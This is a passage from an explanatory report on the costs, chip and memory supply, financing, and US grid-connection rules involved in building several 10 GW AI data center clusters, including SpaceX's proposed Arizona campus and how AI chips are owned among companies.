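| United Kingdom | None | One would add about a fifth to peak demand, and the grid has almost no spare firm capacity |
| Malaysia | None | One would equal about half of peninsular peak demand |

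## Are there enough chips, memory and money for several at once?

In 2026 the world's chipmakers are producing enough AI chips for about three 10 GW clusters a year, but many other buyers want them. If those buyers kept their present share, supplying three clusters would take about four years at the 2026 rate of output, or a little over two years if chip packaging expands as planned. Each cluster would cost around $400 billion. Investors could probably finance one over several years. Three or five would need far more borrowing than any AI project so far, at a time when AI companies' share prices have been falling.

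### What one cluster costs

Epoch AI's 23-site design from October 2025 budgeted $240 billion, with $90 billion for buildings and $150 billion for racks. Most later estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, or about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power. At about the same time, Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reported the brokerage Bernstein's estimate of $35 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power as of May 2026. In June the chairman of Foxconn, which assembles Nvidia's servers, said a 1 GW site with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin racks would cost up to $47 billion, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*.

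One check comes from actual loans for sites that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, will use. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes $34.5 billion of debt for just over 1 GW of computing systems and $15.2 billion for data centers with 1.43 GW of IT power. Dividing each debt by its capacity and adding the results gives about $45 billion per gigawatt.

| Estimate | Cost per GW | Cost of a 10 GW cluster |
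|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | $24 billion (facility power) | $240 billion |
| Epoch AI, November 2025 | $30 billion (facility power) | $300 billion |
| Bernstein, November 2025 | $35 billion (probably facility power) | $350 billion |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | $38 billion (IT power) | $315 billion |
| Anthropic's loans, 2026 | $45 billion (IT power) | $375 billion |
| Foxconn, June 2026 | $47 billion (not specified) | $390–470 billion |

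The spread comes partly from the difference between IT power and facility power, and partly from what each estimate includes. In its first example, Epoch AI priced a GB200 rack at $3 million and left out the network inside each site, while Bernstein counted $3.4 million of computing hardware and $2.5 million of physical infrastructure per rack. The buildings may also have cost more than the amount borrowed, because developers may have put in their own money.

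Chips account for most of the cost. A Vera Rubin rack costs about $9.1 million, so the 3,557 racks in Foxconn's 1 GW site would cost $32 billion, and everything else about $15 billion. Newer racks do more computing per watt, so the price of computing can fall while the price of a gigawatt rises. Nvidia's figure in 2025 was $50–60 billion per gigawatt, which Bernstein suspected was based on future chips. Foxconn's estimate suggests that the cost per gigawatt is indeed rising.

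The earlier estimate of $400 billion per cluster is therefore still reasonable. It excludes on-site power plants, which would add about $27 billion at the turbine prices given earlier. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan capital spending of up to about $740 billion in 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026).

| | One cluster | Three clusters | Five clusters |
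|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $400 billion | $1.2 trillion | $2 trillion |
| Share of the four companies' 2026 spending | 54% | 162% | 270% |
| Cost per year if spread over 2027–2030 | $100 billion | $300 billion | $500 billion |
| Yearly cost as a share of 2026 spending | 14% | 41% | 68% |

The four companies could pay for three clusters by 2030 without spending more than they do now, but they would have to give up two-fifths of their other projects. Much of their planned spending is already for AI data centers, so some of it could go to the clusters instead of smaller sites.

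### How many gigawatts of chips the world makes

Epoch AI estimated from chip sales that AI capacity was 30 GW at the end of 2025. This is the power needed to run every chip sold since 2022 at full load.

Chips sold in 2026 alone may need roughly 27 GW, based on recent growth rates. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Computing per watt has improved by about 40% a year, so the electrical power that new chips need has grown about 1.8-fold a year (2.5 ÷ 1.4). If that rate had held since 2022, about half of the 30 GW would have been sold in 2025, and another year of the same growth would raise annual sales from 15 GW to about 27 GW.

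Counting by chipmaker gives a similar total. Nvidia's expected 2026 output of 23 million H100-equivalents would need about 23 GW at the efficiency of Colossus 2. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, with Broadcom. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second. These would need another 2 GW at the same efficiency. Adding a full year of TPUs and the chips of Amazon and AMD probably brings the total to a little over 30 GW.

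Thirty gigawatts a year is a reasonable working estimate, though it could easily be off by half. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its estimates an uncertainty of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction. It also counts chips when they are delivered, which may be months before they go into service.

Chips produced on this scale would need more power than the United States is expected to have available. Epoch AI's import data suggest that 72% of the world's AI computing since 2022 has gone there. At that share, chips made in 2026 would need about 22 GW of American power, slightly more than the 20 GW available for new data centers through 2030 under RAND's estimate. Actual demand would be lower because chips rarely all run at full load, and some will replace older ones. Even so, chipmakers' and power planners' expectations of how much will be built in the United States can't both hold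 for long.

### Advanced chip fabrication

Almost every leading AI chip starts at TSMC, which prints the processors on silicon wafers. In January 2026, its managers told investors that cloud companies had planned their power supply five or six years earlier and that TSMC's wafers were now the main bottleneck for AI (StatementDog, *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*). In June, its chairman, C.C. Wei, said, "We are trying not to become the bottleneck" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*).

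By October TSMC expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*. The company said it checks customers' orders against their finances, construction progress and access to power, and has sent a team to the United States to look at power supplies and building sites. It still found more demand than it could meet. Wei was less sure about the longer term. He said he could not tell whether the gap would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their requests while TSMC added capacity, according to 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*.

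TSMC's spending is better evidence of demand than its forecasts, because it benefits when investors believe that demand is strong but would suffer most from building factories that nobody needed. It plans $60–64 billion of capital spending in 2026. In October it raised its forecast for sales growth to 44% but did not raise that budget, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

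More money now would add little to chip output in 2027. Wei told investors that a new factory takes two to three years to build, t.media reported. 张 reports in *台积电法说会* that TSMC has nearly 25 construction projects under way, but that a newly announced extra factory for 3-nanometer chips won't start production until the first half of 2028. These chips are TSMC's second most advanced type in volume production. Its second Arizona factory should start production in the third quarter of 2027. TSMC also expects to double its output of 2-nanometer chips in 2027, though phones will use some of them. In the meantime, it is converting older production lines.

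### Packaging

TSMC's CoWoS packaging process mounts finished processors and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on a shared layer of silicon, where thousands of tiny wires connect them. Without this step, neither the processors nor the memory are much use for AI. *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026) found in July that Nvidia and its rivals were short of both advanced wafers and packaging.

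Packaging lines can expand faster than chip factories because their equipment takes seven to nine months or more to arrive. TSMC should be able to package about 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and plans to reach 260,000 by 2028, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026). *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) cites industry talk of at least 200,000 a month in 2027.

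Wei put the growth in demand for CoWoS at roughly 80% a year, which would more than triple demand in the two years that capacity takes to double. Chip designers are therefore turning to other packagers, including Amkor and Intel. These companies can relieve a shortage of packaging, but not of the wafers and memory that go into each package.

### High-bandwidth memory

Memory may limit growth the longest. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it.

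SK hynix expects the world's memory shortage to last through 2030. Its long-term contracts with 14 major customers already cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to Nam (2026), in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*. The company told investors in October that its HBM and its DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, were effectively sold out through 2029. Customers were asking for more than twice what it could supply, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*.

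These statements should be discounted somewhat. The claim about 2029 includes orders that customers are still negotiating, and buyers in a shortage often ask for more than they need, just as data center developers do with grid connections. SK hynix requires deposits, which should discourage some over-ordering. It is also protecting itself against a glut by building the shells of new factories early but installing equipment only as demand appears.

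The market research firm IDC found that supply agreements and committed AI orders take up about half of available memory capacity, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). SK hynix expects the DRAM market to grow by roughly 25% in 2027, by amount of memory, according to 董's *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*. If AI uses half of the supply and gets all of that growth, the amount it uses could grow by 50% without taking any memory from phones and computers. Faster growth would require other buyers to use less, and IDC already expects phone and PC shipments to fall.

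Chip designers can also put less memory on each chip. SK hynix said some customers might use stacks of 8 memory layers instead of 12, which would let them build more AI chips from the same supply. Newer layers hold more data, so each stack would lose less than a third of its capacity. That would help equip a 10 GW cluster, though a chip with less memory may run large models less efficiently.

### How much output the clusters would take

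If the power needed by each year's new chips rose in step with planned CoWoS packaging capacity, it would grow from 30 GW in 2026 to about 45 GW in 2027 and 60 GW in 2028. The increase in 2027 would be close to the 50% growth that memory might allow. The table counts chip output from January 2027 and assumes that it stays at 60 GW a year after 2028.

| Share of world output going to the clusters | Three clusters, output stays at 30 GW a year | Three clusters, output grows | Five clusters, output grows |
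|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 year | 8 months | 1.1 years |
| 50% | 2 years | 1.3 years | 1.9 years |
| 25% | 4 years | 2.3 years | 3.6 years |
| 10% | 10 years | 5.3 years | 8.6 years |

The clusters could plausibly get a quarter of the world's new AI chips if other buyers keep their shares. Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned about 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, an average of 14% each. Three companies of average size would get about 43% of new chips. If each put nearly three-fifths of its chips into a 10 GW cluster, the clusters would get 25% of world output. At that share, the companies would have enough chips for three clusters in the spring of 2029 and for five in the second half of 2030.

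Chip supply would therefore not rule out three clusters by 2030 if TSMC and the memory makers expand on schedule. Building five by then would leave almost no time to install the last chips. A company with a smaller share of the market would have to outbid others or wait.

### How companies are paying

The largest technology companies used to pay for data centers mostly from their profits, but that is becoming impossible. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to overtake their operating cash flow (the cash their businesses generate) in the third quarter. Any spending beyond that cash flow has to come from savings, borrowing or selling new shares.

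These five companies had also committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending by late October, according to a Bloomberg count cited in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). Five clusters would cost two-thirds as much, but the commitments include leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. They may already cover some of the buildings and equipment that the clusters would use. They also leave the companies less able to take on new debt.

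Frontier developers have less cash than the hyperscalers but are growing much faster. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August, according to Epoch AI (2026). Epoch AI estimates that a data center costs about $8.5 billion a year per gigawatt of IT power, including electricity and chip depreciation. A 10 GW cluster would cost about $71 billion a year, or two-thirds of the two companies' annualized revenue in August. Three would cost $212 billion a year. If the chips lasted only three years, one cluster would cost $108 billion a year, slightly more than that revenue.

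### The Anthropic loans

In an August 2026 study, Epoch AI examined whether a fast-growing developer could borrow on the scale it needed. In November 2025, when its revenue was below $9 billion a year, Anthropic announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American computing. Within months, lenders had committed nearly that amount.

Anthropic did not borrow most of the money itself. A company created to finance its chips borrows $34.5 billion from investors led by funds of the asset manager Apollo. The company buys racks of TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments gradually repay the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover money from the racks. Broadcom, which profits from selling the chips, has promised to cover most remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported $29 billion.

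Lenders charged 5.75% interest on most of the debt that Broadcom supports and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that it does not. The difference overstates the value of Broadcom's promise, because the unsupported lenders are also repaid last. Still, the unsupported debt shows that some investors were willing to lend with only Anthropic's payments and the chips as backing.

The buildings are financed in a similar way. Five project companies borrowed $15.2 billion to build data centers, which they will lease to the cloud company Fluidstack. Fluidstack will supply the computing space to Anthropic, and Google will cover part of the losses if Fluidstack fails to pay. The debt for one site, Lake Mariner in New York State, still carries 7.75% interest, perhaps because lenders worry about construction delays.

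From this, Epoch AI concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing growth. Later financing plans fit that view. In early August, lenders were discussing a second package of about $36 billion for Anthropic's chips, structured like the first, according to Forkast. Broadcom and its partners hope to finance more than 20 GW for several developers through 2028, which would require about $690 billion at the first deal's price per gigawatt.

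### What the sell-off changes

Epoch AI's study came out before AI shares fell sharply. The Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, dropped 5.5% on November 5, leaving it about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). An index of chip shares lost a quarter of its value in October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). After another drop on December 4, the Nasdaq was slightly below its level of a month earlier, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens* (2026).

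Investors were worried about the question Epoch AI had studied. By mid-October, 박 reported, they doubted that AI companies could keep raising money or earn enough from what they built, and rising interest rates made both concerns worse. SK hynix, for example, stopped considering a sale of shares in Solidigm, its American storage business, because of market volatility and falling chip stocks.

Orders have held up better than share prices. In the same October call, SK hynix said it expected cloud companies to raise their capital spending by more than 60% in 2027 and planned to spend significantly more itself. A 60% rise over the four largest companies' 2026 plans would be about $440 billion, more than the cost of one cluster. On November 23, Wei said again that the AI trend had not changed, according to *台积电确认AI趋势没变，先进封装产能什么时候能跟上？*, a self-published column by 数码前卫派 (2026). These statements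 come from suppliers, whose orders reflect decisions that customers made months earlier, so a funding shortage would take time to reach them.

The loans to Anthropic are also fairly safe from a fall in share prices. Lenders have already committed the money for the first chips and release it in about 16 stages as racks arrive. New borrowers would pay higher interest, but a well-funded developer could bear some increase. If interest on a $400 billion cluster rose from 5.75% to 8.5%, the owner would pay an extra $11 billion a year at first, about as much as tripling the price of electricity would add.

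A longer slump would do more damage because the protections in these deals could fail together. If demand for AI fell, a developer might miss its payments just when nobody wanted its used chips. Broadcom would also be selling fewer chips, so its promise to cover losses would be worth less. Epoch AI's case study can't test this, since revenue was rising steeply when the lenders agreed to the deals.

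Scaled up from the first deal, Broadcom's promise would be about $240 billion for one 10 GW cluster and $720 billion for three. Nvidia is helping to arrange support for up to $500 billion of computing investment, according to Ruppel (2026) in *Digital Power Digest*, a vendor's newsletter. Even $500 billion would not cover three clusters on Broadcom's terms. Epoch AI's conclusion therefore looks sound for projects of 1 or 2 GW and plausible for one 10 GW cluster built in stages, but it is much weaker for several clusters started at once in a falling market.

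### Why several are harder than one

As with turbines, one rich buyer can get around a shortage by paying more, but several buyers doing so at once mostly raise the price for one another. New chip factories can't relieve the shortage quickly because they take too long to build.

Clusters that use different chips would still compete for the same supplies. Nvidia's processors, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips all depend on the same memory makers and, for the most part, on TSMC. SemiAnalysis expects Nvidia to remain the largest buyer of HBM in 2027, followed by Broadcom. Amazon now buys memory directly instead of leaving it to its design partners. Tesla and SpaceX have started their own chip factory project, Terafab, and are discussing it with TSMC, which insists on running any factory it takes part in.

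Paying more may not get a developer chips or memory sooner either. Wei has said that TSMC does not "play favorites" among its customers when capacity is tight, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Is Pouring $56 Billion Into New Fabs*. SK hynix's long-term contracts favor companies that committed early. A developer that decides in 2027 to build a 10 GW cluster will have to compete for the remaining supply or work with a company that already has a contract.

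OpenAI and Anthropic have so far added computing faster than the world as a whole, because others own most of it and the two companies can take a larger share each year. Epoch AI expects this to become harder within a few years, as the leading developers use much more of the total. Their growth would then depend on how fast chip production grows. Capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI thinks a further acceleration would require dramatic changes in the economy.

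## Who decides which projects get power first?

No single authority in the United States decides which AI projects get power first. A local utility receives the request, but its state commission, the regional grid operator, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and the county can each delay or block part of a project. Many utilities still process requests roughly in the order they arrive. Newer rules tend to favor companies that can pay for grid upgrades in advance, bring their own power plants or cut their demand when the grid is short of power.

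### From request to connection

A developer first asks the local utility for a certain amount of power at a given site and date. The utility's engineers model the grid with the new load added to see which lines and substations would overload. The developer then signs a contract to pay for upgrades, usually backed by a deposit or guarantee, and the utility connects the site in stages as it finishes the work.

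| Step | Who has authority |
|---|---|
| Request for service | The local utility, on terms that its state commission or its own board approves |
| Study of the grid | The utility that owns the lines, and the regional grid operator where there is one |
| Contract and payment for upgrades | The state commission for retail contracts, FERC for the cost of interstate transmission |
| Supply of electricity | The utility and its state commission, or a regional market under FERC's rules |
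| Land use and pollution permits | The county or city, and state agencies |

Large customers usually have no formal interconnection queue like the one for new power plants. Each utility keeps its own list, and a customer's place on it may depend on when the customer applied, when the study of its request was finished or when it signed a contract. One company can hold places on several lists.

Utilities have little freedom to pick the customers they consider most valuable. In December 2025, Arizona's regulators approved a contract for Tucson Electric Power to supply a data center. Commissioner Rene Lopez said the utility had "an obligation to serve without discrimination" whoever the end user was (Arizona Corporation Commission, 2025). A utility can set special terms for large customers as a group, but it can't easily put one AI company ahead of another whose plans it likes less.

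### Texas's cutoff law

Texas sets most of its own rules, because FERC has little authority over its separate grid. Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, covers customers that draw 75 MW or more. Those that connect after 2025 must let their utility cut them off when ERCOT orders outages to prevent a wider collapse. In an emergency, ERCOT can also tell sites with large backup generators to use them or reduce demand.

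The law also discourages speculative requests. Applicants must pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, show that they control the land and disclose similar requests elsewhere in Texas. These requirements would deter some small developers, but not a company planning a $400 billion cluster.

The risk of a cutoff should not deter such a company either. In the winter storm of February 2021, ERCOT's forced outages lasted about 70 hours. A cutoff that long would cost a data center about $88 million per gigawatt, a small fraction of what connecting six months earlier would be worth. The law therefore favors older customers, who are exempt from the cutoff requirement. Among new customers, it favors those that have money and can tolerate interruptions.

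### PJM's attempts to ration power

PJM has less capacity than it needs even without a 10 GW cluster. It buys firm capacity in advance through auctions, and the auction for 2027–28 fell 6,600 MW short of PJM's reliability requirement, according to Certrec, a regulatory compliance firm.

PJM's independent market monitor wanted large customers to wait in a queue until there was enough generation and transmission to serve them. FERC denied the monitor's complaint seeking to establish that PJM could reject large loads. RTO Insider reports that PJM's board had instead chosen to have large customers either bring their own capacity or accept power cuts when PJM asked for them.

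FERC rejected most of that plan on October 9, 2026. *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reports that the commissioners found the plan intruded on state jurisdiction and might be discriminatory. The ruling left decisions about cutting off power to data centers largely to the states, according to SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026). A cluster's risk of being cut off could therefore depend on which state it is in.

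PJM also postponed an emergency purchase of extra power supplies after FERC approved only part of the plan. It had planned to start taking offers on September 30. The main dispute was over who would pay, according to *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’* (Howland, 2026).

FERC has been more willing to help customers that come with their own power plants. In December 2025 it ordered PJM to create three new services for data centers located beside generation, which Troutman Energy Report (2026) describes:

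- An interim service lets a site use spare grid power until the upgrades it needs are complete.
- A firm service guarantees a fixed amount of grid power, which can be less than the site's whole demand.
- A non-firm service provides grid power only when there is enough to spare.

A data center that makes most of its own power could buy less guaranteed service and so avoid expensive upgrades and long delays, according to *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*, an analysis by the law firm Foley & Lardner.

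PJM also has a fast track for new plants. For two years, it will consider up to 10 projects a year, each of at least 250 MW and able to start within three years (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves PJM fast-track review for ‘shovel-ready’ power projects*). Twenty plants of the minimum size would provide 5 GW, less than half of what one cluster and its reserve require, though many could be larger.

### The federal proceeding

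In October 2025 the Energy Department asked FERC to speed up connections for customers that use 20 MW or more. The department argued that FERC has authority over customers that connect directly to interstate transmission lines, according to the law firm White & Case. If FERC accepted that argument, it could write one set of connection rules for much of the country.

FERC was more cautious. On June 18, 2026, it ordered six regional grid operators, including PJM and MISO, to justify their rules for large customers or change them. FERC says it asked for faster studies, protection against shifting costs to other customers, and new services for flexible loads and sites with their own generation. The orders did not themselves change any rules (Foley & Lardner, *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*). FERC commissioner David LaCerte said the agency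 would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*).

Major grid operators filed their proposals for connecting large customers with FERC on November 16. PJM wants to study large customers and new power plants together in a single one-year review, according to *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026). This should help a company that applies with a power plant planned nearby, because PJM could study the two as one project. Other proposals covered flexible loads, customers bringing their own capacity, and clearer information about costs.

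In the opinion article *What data center developers need to know about FERC's large load directives*, electrical engineer Savalia (2026) expects customers who are ready to reduce their demand to get power first. This has already begun in the central plains, where FERC has approved an interruptible service for large customers of the Southwest Power Pool (SPP). It is less certain in PJM, because FERC has just rejected most of a plan that would have relied on such cuts in demand.

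| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Whom it favors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary utility request | In force in much of the country | Early applicants |
| Texas Senate Bill 6 | In force | Customers connected before 2026, and new ones with money and backup power |
| PJM's choice of own capacity or cuts | Mostly rejected by FERC | Would have favored flexible users and those with their own plants |
| PJM's services for sites beside power plants | Ordered by FERC | Customers with their own plants |
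| PJM's joint study of loads and plants | Proposed | Probably customers that arrive with a plant |
| SPP's interruptible service | Approved by FERC | Flexible users |

Money helps under all of these rules, although none of them is an auction for connections. A rich company can post larger deposits, pay for upgrades early, buy batteries or take over a site that already has a connection.

### SpaceX's campus in Arizona

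SpaceX's proposed Colossus 3 campus in Cochise County, Arizona, would draw up to 6 GW, 60% as much as a 10 GW cluster. That is nearly two-thirds of the record peak demand of Arizona Public Service, which serves about 1.5 million homes and businesses, according to *Elon Musk's SpaceX is betting $74 billion on AI data centers* (Occhino, 2026). The campus would need 1.5 GW at startup, more than the total generating capacity of the cooperative that would supply it, according to *Arizona's Attorney General Wants SpaceX's $50 Billion AI Data Center Vote Delayed* (Faisal, 2026).

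A SpaceX subsidiary, Tombstone Resources, applied to Cochise County for a permit on October 30. The county's Planning and Zoning Commission is due to vote on December 9 (Giella, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceX data centers face key votes on same day*). But the commission can only decide whether SpaceX may build on the land and on what conditions. According to Tucson Daily Brief's *SpaceX asks Cochise County to keep its Dec. 9 data center hearing* (2026), which draws on the company's letter and county records, the local retailer, Sulphur Springs Valley Electric Cooperative, and its wholesale supplier, Arizona Electric Power Cooperative, must agree on a power contract with SpaceX. The state's utility regulator must then approve it.

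The regulator set up this process in August. Its staff will check that a contract is in the public interest, that the rates are reasonable and that other customers do not subsidize the data center, according to the Arizona Corporation Commission (2026). These checks protect existing customers, but they don't include comparing SpaceX's request with other companies' plans. FERC's June orders do not apply here, because the county is outside the territory of the six regional operators.

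SpaceX has offered to pay about $3.6 billion for grid upgrades over four stages, including $0.5 billion in the first. The cooperatives would own the equipment. The offer comes to $600 million per gigawatt, or about 1.5% of the cost of the data centers and chips. Rules that make large customers pay for upgrades are therefore unlikely to keep out the largest customers.

SpaceX values the campus at $50 billion, but 6 GW of data centers filled with chips would cost about $240 billion. The $50 billion would pay for about 1.25 GW, close to the startup load. SpaceX may have priced only the early part of the project or left out most of the chips. The county application doesn't include a total.

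The source of the electricity is also unclear. SpaceX says that it and the wholesale cooperative would buy power from across the western grid, and that the coal and gas plant next door has no direct contract to serve the campus. Davis reports in *SpaceX data center near Willcox eyes solar, wind power, utility executive says* that the supply would be largely solar and wind and would eventually require new transmission lines. Faisal reports plans for up to 24 gigawatt-hours of batteries, enough to run the full campus for four hours. They would help at peak times but would not last through a windless night.

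On November 19 Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, asked the commission to postpone its vote until state and federal agencies had finished their reviews. If the commission went ahead anyway, she wanted the permit to take effect only after every other approval. SpaceX replied on November 24 that waiting would only delay those approvals. On December 1 the county's supervisors voted 3–0 to tell Mayes that her request deserved no more weight than a letter from any private citizen outside the county, according to Tucson Daily Brief's *Cochise supervisors vote 3-0 to tell Mayes her SpaceX data center letter* (2026).

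County planners have proposed a compromise, described in Tucson Daily Brief's *County planners recommend approving SpaceX's Cochise data center, with 13 conditions* (2026). Before each stage, SpaceX would need letters from the cooperatives about how much power is available, and it could not connect that stage until they confirmed the supply. The county itself would not judge whether the grid can handle the load.

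SpaceX is right that a county permit would not give it electricity. Mayes's concern is still reasonable, because under the planners' conditions SpaceX could build a stage before anyone had confirmed power for it. The county could then face pressure to help finish a project it had allowed to start. Even if the commission approves the permit on December 9, someone can appeal to the supervisors, and the power contract will still need state approval.

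### Who pays on household bills

A large data center can affect household bills, most visibly through the cost of new lines and substations. A contract like SpaceX's can assign that cost to the data center customer, but contracts are less effective at covering regional upgrades or power plants that a utility builds for a customer that never arrives.

The Energy Department addressed the second problem in an October filing, urging close tracking of whether projects start up, shrink or get canceled, so that the customers responsible pay for the generation built for them (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). Consumer advocates from five states objected that FERC's June order to PJM did not settle who pays for upgrades to the wider network (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*).

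Even a data center that pays for all its own equipment can raise other customers' bills by making electricity scarcer. PJM's auction price for capacity rose from about $29 per megawatt per day for 2024–25 to about $333 for 2027–28. Data centers were one cause, along with plant closures and changes in how PJM counts firm capacity. A household that adds 3 kilowatts to peak demand would pay about $365 a year at the higher price, up from $32, if its supplier passed on the full cost. Many households pay less because their utilities own power plants.

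At the same price, 11.5 GW of capacity for a 10 GW cluster would cost about $1.4 billion a year. That is less than 2% of the cluster's total annual cost, so it would hardly discourage the owner. High capacity prices are therefore a poor way to limit AI demand, and they would burden households long before they burdened a frontier developer.

Utilities argue that large customers can also lower bills. TEP explains that most of a utility's costs are fixed, so steady new demand spreads them over more electricity. This works better when a utility has spare capacity than when it must build expensive plants and lines for the new customer. SpaceX estimates in its Arizona application that residential rates could fall by 10% to 40%. The local cooperative warns in a letter that these savings depend on state approval and on agreements still under negotiation, and "are not guaranteed."

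### Ballot measures and moratoriums

Voters sided against data center development in 37 of the 38 local ballot contests with complete counts in November 2026, according to Occhino. These contests don't measure national opinion, since they tend to take place where opposition is already organized. But a 10 GW campus would attract at least as much attention as the projects in these contests, and its developer would need local approval somewhere.

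In Cochise County, planners counted more than 1,000 public comments on the campus and described the response as "overwhelmingly opposed." Letters against the project fill 2,672 pages in the county's files, compared with 216 pages in favor. Supporters include three state lawmakers and the mayor of nearby Benson. The planners still recommended approval, because public opinion is only one of ten points they consider.

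Local resistance can be easier to avoid than a shortage of power. Brownsville, Texas, began a 90-day moratorium on data centers in early November, but the moratorium does not apply to SpaceX's planned $24 billion campus nearby. Earlier in the year, Brownsville released the land from its city limits at SpaceX's request, after the company offered $220 million for water and wastewater projects. Starbase, a city that grew up around SpaceX's launch site, then annexed the land.

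The Brownsville campus would generate its own electricity, so it doesn't need a place on a utility's list. It did need an air permit, which Texas regulators issued on November 16 for 35 gas turbines with 750 MW of capacity. Its developer also wants a tax break. Cameron County's commissioners voted 3–2 against pursuing one, but Starbase's commission will consider one of its own on December 9. Giella reports that two of the three Starbase commissioners work for SpaceX.

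State politics may matter more than limits set by cities. Outgoing Texas governor Greg Abbott told the state's environmental agency to pause data center permits while it evaluates the centers' effects. His elected successor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised to freeze approvals until lawmakers pass new protections. A company planning a 10 GW cluster in Texas would therefore have to allow for a delay even if it had its own turbines.

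### What a national ranking would require

To rank projects nationally, the US government would first need a single register of requests, with duplicates removed. It would then need criteria, such as how soon a site can start, how much it can cut its demand, or how much its computing matters to the economy or national security. To judge the last of these, the government would need to know who will use the chips and for what, which companies rarely disclose.

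Congress would probably also have to change the law. States control retail service and most decisions about power plants, and FERC's October decision shows that even a regional plan can quickly conflict with that authority. Utilities would need permission to favor some customers over others, and lawmakers would have to decide what happens to customers who already have contracts. Federal control is stronger on federal and military land, but most data centers are elsewhere.

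If the country wanted one cluster finished quickly, ranking projects could prevent the power from being split among three companies, each with enough for only a third of a cluster. But a ranking would also give officials great influence over which AI companies grow, and every company would lobby for a high place. Ranking projects only by readiness would avoid much of that problem, though it would still favor the companies with the most money.

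No country appears to rank all its AI projects for power, but some have narrower systems:

- **Singapore** comes closest. In 2023 its government compared more than 20 proposals for new data centers and chose four, with about 80 MW in total. That is less than 1% of a 10 GW cluster.
- **The Netherlands** lets grid companies move certain customers ahead on crowded parts of the grid, including hospitals, the police and housing. Commercial data centers do not get this priority.
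- **Britain** reordered its queue of power plants and batteries in 2025 to favor projects that were ready and fitted the government's energy plan. That ranking covered supply rather than AI companies' demand.
- **China** steers data centers toward regions with plenty of power, but it has not published a national order in which AI projects receive electricity.

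## How is computing power divided among AI companies?

Five US companies own most of the world's AI computing. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, rent almost all of the computing they use, often from companies that invest in them, compete with them, or both. If three 10 GW clusters opened on terms like today's, OpenAI might use a third of the capacity, Anthropic a little over a quarter and Google's AI lab about 15%.

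### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 63% of the world's AI computing in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025. Google had about a quarter, or 5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Almost 4 million of those came from its own TPUs, while the other four companies rely mainly on Nvidia. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or computing they rent abroad.

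Epoch AI gets these figures by dividing its estimates of chip sales among the buyers, using company disclosures, analysts' reports and capital spending. *AI Chip Owners* credits a chip to the company that controls it, so a chip that Anthropic rents from Amazon counts as Amazon's. Every TPU counts as Google's, but Epoch AI plans to revisit this because Broadcom intends to sell some directly to customers such as Anthropic (Epoch AI, 2026).

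Most hyperscalers rent out some of their chips, the largest supply their own AI labs, and Google and Meta use some to run systems that choose advertisements and posts. Epoch AI can't tell which use is largest, so chip ownership is a poor guide to who is training the most capable models.

### Who uses them

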